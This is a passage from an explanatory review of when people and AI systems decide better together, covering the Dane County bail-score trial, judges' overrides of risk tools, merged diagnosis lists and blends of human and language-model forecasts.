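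The problem also arises outside courts. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where researchers can observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only if an agency decided to investigate. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided part of the problem by randomising which cases the judge saw with a PSA recommendation.

### Other traps

If a task is too easy for one party, the team has almost nothing to gain. A team can beat its better member by at most that member's error rate, so if the AI is right 97 per cent of the time, the team can add at most 3 points. Finding no complementarity on such a task is little evidence of how well people and AI work together. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking cases that are hard for both, but the team will then have more room for improvement than it would in its ordinary work.

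Many experiments also use lay volunteers for decisions that professionals normally make. This tends to exaggerate the benefit of AI help, because novices have more to gain from it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, lists gains of 0.13 to 0.17 in AUC for readers who were not radiologists. AUC is the chance that a reader ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A specialist who already scored 0.9 could gain at most 0.1. Volunteers may also miss AI errors that a professional would have caught, so these studies can overstate augmentation and understate the opportunity.

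The answers being compared also have to come from the same number of people. If three people are each right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. Comparing three people without AI to one person with AI would therefore make the AI look harmful even if it had no effect. Shi and colleagues found and removed a similar imbalance in their own data.

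Researchers can also distort a comparison by withholding information from one side. To keep conditions equal, they may show people only the data the AI receives, although a real judge also hears the lawyers and a real doctor talks to the patient. Such a study may miss the person's main contribution.

### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, or they may have the same information but differ in what they can do with it. They tested each source in an experiment.

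In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. Everyone saw the location, size and number of rooms, which the AI also used, but only some people saw a photograph. Each person made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then made a final estimate.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |

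Only the teams with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. People who were much worse than the AI still improved its estimates because they could see the photographs and it couldn't. An AI that could interpret the photographs might have erased much of this advantage. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: the more the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability at which complementarity is possible.

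In the experiment on abilities, 144 people identified objects in 15 distorted photographs with the help of one of two AI systems. Both systems were wrong on 4 of the 15, but Hemmer and colleagues had trained one of them to do well on images that people find difficult. People alone were right about 70 per cent of the time. With the ordinary system they reached 75 per cent, and with the specially trained one 85 per cent. The opportunity was 6 per cent with the ordinary system and 25 per cent with the specially trained one. The special training made the system less accurate overall, but the experiment doesn't show this because Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that the systems would tie. On the full test set, the specially trained system was wrong 34 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the ordinary one.

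A team can sometimes exceed the ceiling in the four-way table by finding an answer that neither party had. If a person values a house at $400,000, the AI estimates $600,000 and the true price is $500,000, the average of the two estimates is exactly right. On three of the 15 houses in the experiment, the teams' average error was lower than both the people's and the AI's.

### How similar the errors can be

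In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how different the errors of a person and an AI have to be for the two together to do better than either alone. They had 145 people and five image-recognition systems classify distorted photographs, and the people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model used photographs with known answers to estimate how accurate the people and the systems were and how strongly their confidence in each label was correlated. It then combined their answers on new photographs.

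They set a higher bar than usual. A person paired with a machine had to beat two people and also two machines, since any second opinion tends to help. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. In the model, a pair's accuracy rises with a quantity r. For two equally skilled parties,

r = d × √(2 / (1 + ρ)),

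where d measures how well each one separates the right label from the wrong ones, and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.7, a second person raises r to 1.08 times d. With ρ at 0.4, an equally skilled machine raises it to 1.20 times d. The full formula also covers unequal partners. At these correlations, a machine with only about 80 per cent of a person's skill would still be a more useful partner for her than a second person. A much weaker machine would not be, and a machine that was far better than the person would gain more from another machine.

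Confidence ratings help because they indicate which to believe when the person and the AI disagree. On the most distorted images, the full model was right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent when it had no confidence information and did not correct for each party's typical mistakes. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists that as a condition for complementarity, along with the person and the AI making different errors.

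*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* notes that the theoretical analysis by Steyvers and colleagues assumes each party's skill and the correlation between the two parties are known. In practice, an institution has to estimate these, and the uncertainty can make complementarity harder to achieve. A bail court, for example, would have to estimate them from the defendants it released.

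## Risk scores in court

Imai and colleagues describe the Dane County trial as the first randomised experiment on how an algorithmic risk score, the PSA, affects real judges in criminal cases. The judge made about as many errors with the PSA as without it, and a court that followed the PSA's recommendations automatically would have imposed more needless bail. A well-known earlier simulation had suggested that an algorithm could do much better than judges. Both results can be right, because the studies examined different algorithms, used in different ways in different courts.

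### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant: his age, and eight facts about his current charge and criminal record. It doesn't use race or gender. The points tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR for short), show how much each fact adds to the predicted risk of a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Here is how they apply to an invented defendant, aged 20 and accused of theft:

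| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

A 23-year-old with the same record would get 5 points for a new arrest instead of 7, and a score of 4 instead of 5. If the 20-year-old were charged with a violent offence, he would get three more points in the last column, enough for a violence flag. A clerk could do the sums by hand. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

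Dane County then used a fixed formula to turn the three results into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The formula also accounted for local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. When researchers compare the judge with "the PSA alone", they mean this recommendation, so they are testing a forecast and a local policy together.

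### How the trial worked

A court clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, but not odd-numbered ones, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest. So the judge often knew things the PSA leaves out.

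The county assigned cases this way from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of all the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of their method rather than the final analysis. Their counts show how often the judge and the recommendation agreed:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
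|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge imposed bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed the PSA 70 per cent of the time when they saw it, but that figure is how often the judge agreed with the PSA without seeing it.

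The judge's agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points when she saw the printout, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the PSA recommended cash bail, she imposed it in 52 per cent of cases with the printout and 43 per cent without. When it recommended release, she imposed bail in 11 per cent of cases with the printout and 15 per cent without. These shifts largely offset each other, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

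The PSA changed few decisions, however. If the judge only ever moved towards its recommendation, it altered about one in eighteen. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, her error rate would have fallen by less than six percentage points.

### Comparing error rates that nobody can observe

The selective labels problem leaves the judge's error rate unknown, both with and without the PSA. But randomisation makes it possible to work out the difference between the two rates, as Ben-Michael and colleagues prove. An invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows how:

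| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned | 600 | 605 |
| Released and missed court | 150 | 135 |
| Got bail | 250 | 260 |

According to the records, the judge wrongly released 15 fewer people with the score. Needless bails are harder to count, but defendants were assigned to the groups at random, so roughly the same number in each group, R, would have returned if released. Without the score, the judge released 600 of these people, so R − 600 got bail needlessly. With the score, the judge released 605, so R − 605 did. The judge therefore imposed 5 fewer needless bails and made 20 fewer errors in all, whatever the value of R.

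In general, let W be the share of defendants whom the judge released and who missed court, and C the share whom she released and who returned. Then

change in error rate = (W with score − W without) − (C with score − C without).

Every term on the right comes from people the judge released. Someone who thinks one kind of error is worse can multiply the second bracket by the harm of a needless bail divided by the harm of a wrong release.

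The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this frightened some of them into returning to court. It also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't change how the judge decides the next. If a judge learned how the PSA weighs a criminal record and did the same in cases without a printout, the PSA would look less useful than it was. To reduce this risk, the researchers used only each person's first arrest in the trial, and they found no sign that earlier cases had affected later ones in this way.

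Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because no defendant in the trial had his bail set by the PSA alone. In the group without printouts, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and their behaviour was recorded. She also imposed bail on 89 people for whom it recommended release, and how they would have behaved on a signature release is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the largest and smallest differences in error rates consistent with the records, using the group with printouts to narrow the range. If the whole range favours the judge, she did better regardless of how those people would have behaved.

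### What the trial found

Seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's total errors, wrong releases or needless bails. This was true for missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for men, women, white and non-white defendants considered separately. The trial therefore found no evidence of augmentation, let alone complementarity.

That result is less encouraging than the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which teams tended to outperform both members when the person was better than the AI. The Dane County judge appears to have been better than the PSA, yet it gave her no detectable help. She may already have known most of the information it provided, because she sets bail routinely and could see much of the same criminal history. Many laboratory participants, by contrast, are new to their task.

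In an earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated as risky, although gender is not one of the nine facts it uses. It had little effect on racial differences. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, so the gender finding needs confirmation from the full data.

Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, without significantly reducing wrong releases. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was clearly better overall if a needless bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

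Much of the PSA's disadvantage comes from its severity. It recommended bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of defendants had a new violent offence on record, so the great majority of those recommendations were needless if violent crime is the only outcome that counts. That test is harsh, because the recommendations were also meant to guard against missed hearings and other crimes. The results are good evidence that Dane County's formula was too severe for anyone who gives substantial weight to avoiding needless bail, but much weaker evidence that the judge was better than the scores at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

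Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule that would show the judge the PSA only when it helped. For new crimes, the best simple rule was to show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the defendant had a violence flag. This would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. A similar rule for when to follow the recommendation without asking the judge would have lowered the error rate by 0.4 points under the most pessimistic assumptions.

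### A language model in the judge's place

The same method can test any algorithm on the trial's cases, including one the court never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the facts behind the PSA to Llama 3, an open language model Meta released in 2024. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, described the risks of releasing and of jailing someone, and asked for a 0 or a 1 followed by an explanation. Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge for every outcome and group of defendants, and it did not make significantly fewer wrong releases.

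This is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than Llama 3. The researchers also gave it only a list of facts about age, charges and criminal record, without the police account or the lawyers' arguments. It had to give its answer before its explanation, so it could not reason its way to a decision. The researchers reported only one prompt, and a different description of the risks might have made the model more lenient.

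The test also replaced the judge instead of helping her. A study of risk scores cannot show whether a judge decides better when she can consult a language model, for example to summarise a file, find a precedent or challenge her first impression. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, but their review covers risk prediction and leaves out tools for legal research and drafting.

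### An earlier simulation with the opposite result

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with a machine-learning algorithm. The paper estimated that using the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

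These figures depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases went to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used the people whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. They had no such comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they tried a range of assumptions about what those defendants would have done.

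Their results suggest that the judges were inconsistent. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next most dangerous people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

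The gap between this result and Dane County's has several likely causes, and the easiest to miss is where each study drew the line between release and bail. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released:

| | Gets bail | Needless bails | Wrong releases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Algorithm, as many bails as the judge | 25 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
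| Algorithm, stricter threshold | 36 | 23 | 7 | 30 |

This invented algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does. It makes six fewer errors than she does if it imposes bail on as many people, but one more if its threshold is stricter. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate or the same crime rate, so they tested how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a recommendation that used the county's existing threshold, which was stricter than the judge's.

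The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The PSA adds up a handful of points. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. Most risk tools use only a few facts about each person, which leaves few patterns that only a complex model could detect.

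Under New York law, judges could consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The Dane County judge also had to consider the risk of new crimes and the defendant's ties to the community. She may also have been better at the task than the average New York judge, or had better information. A county cannot tell from either study whether its own judges need help.

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a court in which the algorithm decides, but in the Dane County trial, the judge was free to ignore the PSA's advice and did so in a quarter of the cases where she saw it. If judges reject a very accurate algorithm's advice in the wrong cases, most of its simulated gains will disappear. The trial is therefore the better guide to what happens when a court gives its judges a score, though the simulation is more useful for estimating how much room there may be for improvement.

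Rambachan's later analysis of the New York data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, supports using algorithms more selectively. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the decisions where those mistakes occurred was an improvement, but whether replacing every decision would be better depended on assumptions about how the court weighs its goals.

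### What overrides contain

A judge who overrides a risk score may know something the score leaves out, may be making a mistake, or may be pursuing a goal unrelated to prediction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of judges in the bail courts it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent are the best evidence that human discretion can add something to a risk score.

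To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and whether the defendant lived out of state. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, adding these details made the better judges' decisions easier to predict, which suggests that those judges were using them consistently. The better judges were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was probably about six people.

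This suggests two ways to improve on the average override. A court could add the useful details to the algorithm, which would reduce the judges' advantage. Or it could let only judges with a good record of overrides depart freely from the score. For the second option, the court would have to measure each judge's record, despite the selective labels problem, and accept that judges have unequal powers.

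Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges in Virginia override a sentencing tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these overrides were related to the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black offenders received longer ones.

Not all of these departures are errors of prediction. Youth raises the PSA's estimate of the risk of rearrest, but many people think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence because he is less mature. A judge who shares that view can accept the forecast and still override the recommendation. Longer sentences for Black offenders are much harder to explain innocently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest bias against people outside the judge's own group, though the association could also reflect facts about the cases that the researchers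 did not have.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to the protection from blame that a recommendation gives the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but she can point out that the algorithm recommended leniency. She has less need of this protection when she jails people needlessly, because nobody can identify them. If this is right, the wording of a recommendation can change decisions even when the judge learns nothing new from the score behind it.

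Laboratory studies have tested risk scores on people with no legal training and no reputation to protect. Green and Chen asked participants to predict defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, people with advice were more accurate than those without it but clearly less accurate than the algorithm, which is augmentation without complementarity. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effects among high-risk defendants differed by race. A tool can therefore improve average accuracy and still widen a racial gap because of how people respond to it. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the advice.

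Frequent overrides are some evidence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In Virginia, the tool's influence also declined over time. But a judge who rejects a quarter of the recommendations can still accept the ones that are wrong, so the override rate alone is not enough to rule out automation bias.

Other field studies are more favourable to risk tools but less reliable. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, covered 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after courts and other agencies adopted a tool. At that ratio, an incarceration rate of 40 per cent would fall to about 30 per cent. Reoffending also fell slightly. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and places that adopt a risk tool often change other policies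 at the same time.

### Decisions with no outcome to score

Bail decisions are unusually easy to study because a defendant either returns to court or doesn't. Sentencing involves a forecast too, but judges must also consider how much punishment an offender deserves and whether the sentence will deter others. A judge may impose a longer sentence because a crime was especially cruel, not because she expects the offender to reoffend. Researchers who score her only on reoffending will still count the extra time as an error if the offender would not have reoffended.

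In a simulation of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The state legislature had introduced the tool to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so by that aim the result would have been an improvement. Someone who cares more about preventing crime could disagree.

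For many other judicial decisions, researchers do not have even a partial outcome to measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of whether a legal opinion is correct and whether an award of damages is appropriate. No later event shows that a judge read a statute correctly. Appeals do not settle the question, because losing parties appeal only some decisions and the higher court's ruling is another judgement about the law. Judges might be most tempted to consult a language model for this kind of work, but an experiment like the one in Dane County would have no outcomes to count.

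## Combining judgements made separately in diagnosis and forecasting

The Dane County judge saw the PSA's recommendation and then decided for herself. A court could instead record her own estimate before she sees the tool's, and combine the two by a fixed rule such as an average. She would not have to tell good advice from bad, because the rule would settle every disagreement. In medical diagnosis, such combinations have outperformed both people and AI. In forecasting, the results are mixed, and the failures help show when a weaker party is worth including.

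### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate the prices of many houses. Neither is biased, so each one's errors average out to zero, but one party's errors are usually larger. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the better party's errors, s₂ that of the weaker party's, and ρ the correlation between them. If the rule puts weight w on the weaker party, the variance of the combined error is

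(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂.

For a very small w, this differs from the better party's own variance by about 2w(ρs₁s₂ − s₁²). Adding some weight on the weaker party therefore helps only if ρ is below s₁/s₂. Here are the results for s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1.5:

| Correlation between errors | Error of a plain average | Best weight on the weaker party | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
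| 0 | 0.90 | 31% | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 1.05 | 20% | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0% | 1.00 |

If the better party's error is 1.00 and the weaker party's is 1.50, a plain average of their judgements beats the better party alone only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. The best weighting beats the better party at any correlation below 0.67. If the weaker party's errors were more than 1.73 times as large as the better party's, a plain average would do worse than the better party even if their errors were uncorrelated. But an institution needs past cases with known answers to find the best weighting.

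The person and the AI also need to give more than a yes or a no, such as a probability, a confidence rating or a ranked list. When two yes-or-no answers disagree, a weighted vote always sides with the party that has more weight, so the pair does only as well as that party alone. A rule such as "yes if either says yes" avoids this, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

### Merging lists of diagnoses

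Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, merged ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They used data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students diagnose short written cases. A case's author and a panel of experts settle the correct diagnosis before anyone else attempts it. The data included 40,762 answers from physicians on 2,133 cases. About three-fifths of the physicians were residents, who are still in training.

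Zöller and colleagues gave the same cases to five language models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. Each model listed the five diagnoses it rated most probable, in order.

To merge the lists, a program first matched each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that gives synonyms the same code. It then gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight for whoever wrote the list, and added them up. Here is an invented example:

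| Diagnosis | Physician (weight 1) | Model (weight 1.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1st: 1.0 | 2nd: 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Heart failure | – | 1st: 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumonia | 2nd: 0.5 | 3rd: 0.4 | 0.9 |

Pulmonary embolism comes first on the merged list, although the model has more weight and ranked it second.

The program learned the weights from a fifth of the cases, and Zöller and colleagues tested them on the rest, repeating this with many different splits. A physician or model gained more weight for a correct answer when more of the others were wrong. In a group of three, a correct answer added two-thirds of a point if both others were wrong, a third if one was wrong, and nothing if all three were right. All physicians shared one weight, because many had answered only a few cases.

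Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85 per cent of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model, and adding a model improved the results of both single physicians and physician groups. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, usually helped a little.

Any second opinion was likely to bring some improvement. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study on the same platform, found that even groups of two physicians diagnosed more accurately than individuals. Zöller and colleagues therefore compared groups of the same size. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The overall pattern held in the five most common medical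 specialties.

Physicians could help stronger models because they knew some of the answers the models missed. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, most often in first place. So a physician was right and the model wrong in at least a tenth of all cases, which is the opportunity in the four-way table. Groups of five physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 55 to 65 per cent of the cases a model missed. The models also helped physicians. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and the models listed it in 31 to 51 per cent of those.

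The merging rule could identify correct diagnoses because the wrong ones varied. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so there are many possible wrong answers. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did when both were wrong. Correct diagnoses therefore tended to receive points from several lists, while most wrong ones did not. Bail decisions lack this advantage because, if the only options are bail and release, a judge and an AI that are both wrong have given the same wrong answer.

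The gains in ordinary practice would probably be smaller. The platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value, and physicians misdiagnosed them more often than studies of clinics and emergency departments generally report. For this reason, Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they found an upper bound. They also simulated the groups from existing answers, so the study doesn't show what a doctor would do with a merged list.

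All five models are also old, dating from 2023 or early 2024, and current models are far more capable. Adding physicians helped the best of the five least. The arithmetic of averaging may explain this, since the smaller the AI's errors are relative to the physician's, the less correlated the two must be for the physician to help. The study is good evidence that merging can work, but its numbers should not be applied to current models. Whether a physician still adds anything depends on how often she knows the answer in the cases they miss.

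### Why forecasting is a clean test

A published medical case may be in a model's training data, but the outcome of a future event cannot be. Forecasting also avoids the selective labels problem, since the outcome usually becomes known whatever anyone predicted.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

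Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

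The test is clean only if the AI makes its forecasts before the outcome is known. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the outcome can leak into a test on past events. The model's training data may contain the outcome, or the evidence researchers supply may include information from after the forecast date.

Filtering search results by date does not reliably prevent the second kind of leak. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) repeated searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using filters meant to exclude later pages. One search service still returned results that nearly revealed the answer to 92 per cent of the questions. A model that used these results scored 0.080, far better than any model scored with evidence collected before the outcomes were known.

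### Blends that fell short

Tao and colleagues built their main test from evidence they had saved while the questions were still open. They took 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets where people trade contracts on future events. The price of a contract serves as a forecast: if a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 70 cents, the market's forecast is about 70 per cent. Collection began in September 2026, and 144 of the questions had been settled when Tao and colleagues scored the forecasts. Four language models made forecasts from the saved search results without seeing the price. Tao and colleagues then blended the average of the models' forecasts with the market's:

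| Forecast | Brier score, last forecast | Brier score, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Market alone | 0.176 | 0.199 |

The blend did slightly worse than the market, even though it gave the models a weight of only one-fifth. Tao and colleagues took this weight from a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, in which a blend beat both the model and a human crowd. With 144 questions, a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance. The safest reading is that the models added nothing useful to the market price.

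When the models trailed the market badly, it was mostly because they lacked public information the traders had. This accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence. In one case, the models' searches found projections that a new album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. Traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99 per cent, and the album sold 61,000. Better searches could therefore change the result, and stronger models than these four exist. But GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model that Tao and colleagues also tested, still trailed the market, at 0.208.

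A market price is an unusually strong human forecast, though it may not be purely human because traders can use AI. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that an average of language models had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of a prediction market. An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues found that a group of models matched a human crowd, but those people each answered once, without interacting, whereas traders update their forecasts and react to one another. So an AI might greatly improve an ordinary committee's forecast even if it adds nothing to a busy market's.

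In the other notable failure, the people were the weaker forecasters. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and AI systems to predict which of 30 technology projects then raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most. The people and the AI systems all used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The AI systems and 346 managers compared the projects in pairs, with each manager judging a few pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects.

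Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the final ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining the best investor with the best model gave 0.67, so adding the investor made the model's ranking worse. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, although that gain could be due to chance.

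Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which people add noise to a machine's better judgement. The comparison favoured people in one way, because the researchers picked the best investor after seeing the results, which a firm could not do. But 30 projects is a small sample, and even the gap between the best model and the best investor was not quite significant (p = 0.063). People also could not draw on what they might have learned by meeting the founders or trying the product.

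The choice of score also affects the ranking of the human forecasters. The managers' top five projects raised 85 per cent as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised 50 per cent. An institution that only wanted to find the biggest successes would have preferred the managers, despite their much lower correlation.

### A blend that won

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, improved on strong forecasts by blending in weaker ones. They collected 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or, for about a tenth of them, a statistical model. Four fairly weak language models then made forecasts from the question alone, without web search or the existing forecast.

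The existing forecasts, once corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence, had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best language model scored 0.0946, about 25 per cent worse. The blend scored 0.0732, 3.35 per cent better than the existing forecasts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9). These scores are not comparable with those in ForecastGym, which left out questions whose answers already looked nearly certain.

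The blending rule used settled questions to learn separate weights for each source of forecasts. For a source with little history, it relied mostly on weights learned from all the sources together.

The gains differed greatly between sources. The blend improved the Brier score by about 0.005 on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform, and by 0.004 on Manifold, a prediction market. On Polymarket, the improvement was only 0.0004, which could be due to chance. Within markets and crowds, the models' total weight fell from 0.20 for the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 for the quarter with the most. Perhaps large groups of people have already found most of what a model could add, though participation may also be linked to other differences between the questions.

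This is weaker evidence than a live tournament would provide, because the models made their forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but could not rule out leaks entirely. In a later test on 1,173 new questions, the blend again did better, but the confidence interval for its advantage included zero.

### When the weaker party helps

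Tiwari and colleagues also derive the condition for a blend to succeed. Let g be the existing forecast, f the forecast someone wants to add, and y the outcome. Putting weight w on the added forecast gives a Brier score of

score of g + 2wM + w²A,

where M is the average of (f − g)(g − y) and A is the average of (f − g)². The last term is never negative, so a positive weight can help only if M is negative. That means the added forecast tends to be lower than the existing one when the existing one is too high, and higher when it is too low. In other words, when the two disagree, the added forecast must tend to point towards the truth. For unbiased errors, M equals ρs₁s₂ − s₁², so this is the same condition as ρ < s₁/s₂.

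The formula helps explain the failure in ForecastGym. Fitting it to the scores for the last forecasts gives an M of about +0.0045, which means that when the models disagreed with the market, they tended to point slightly away from the truth. For all forecasts together, M is about zero. These estimates come from rounded scores and few questions, but they suggest that no positive weight on the models, however small, would have improved on the market price.

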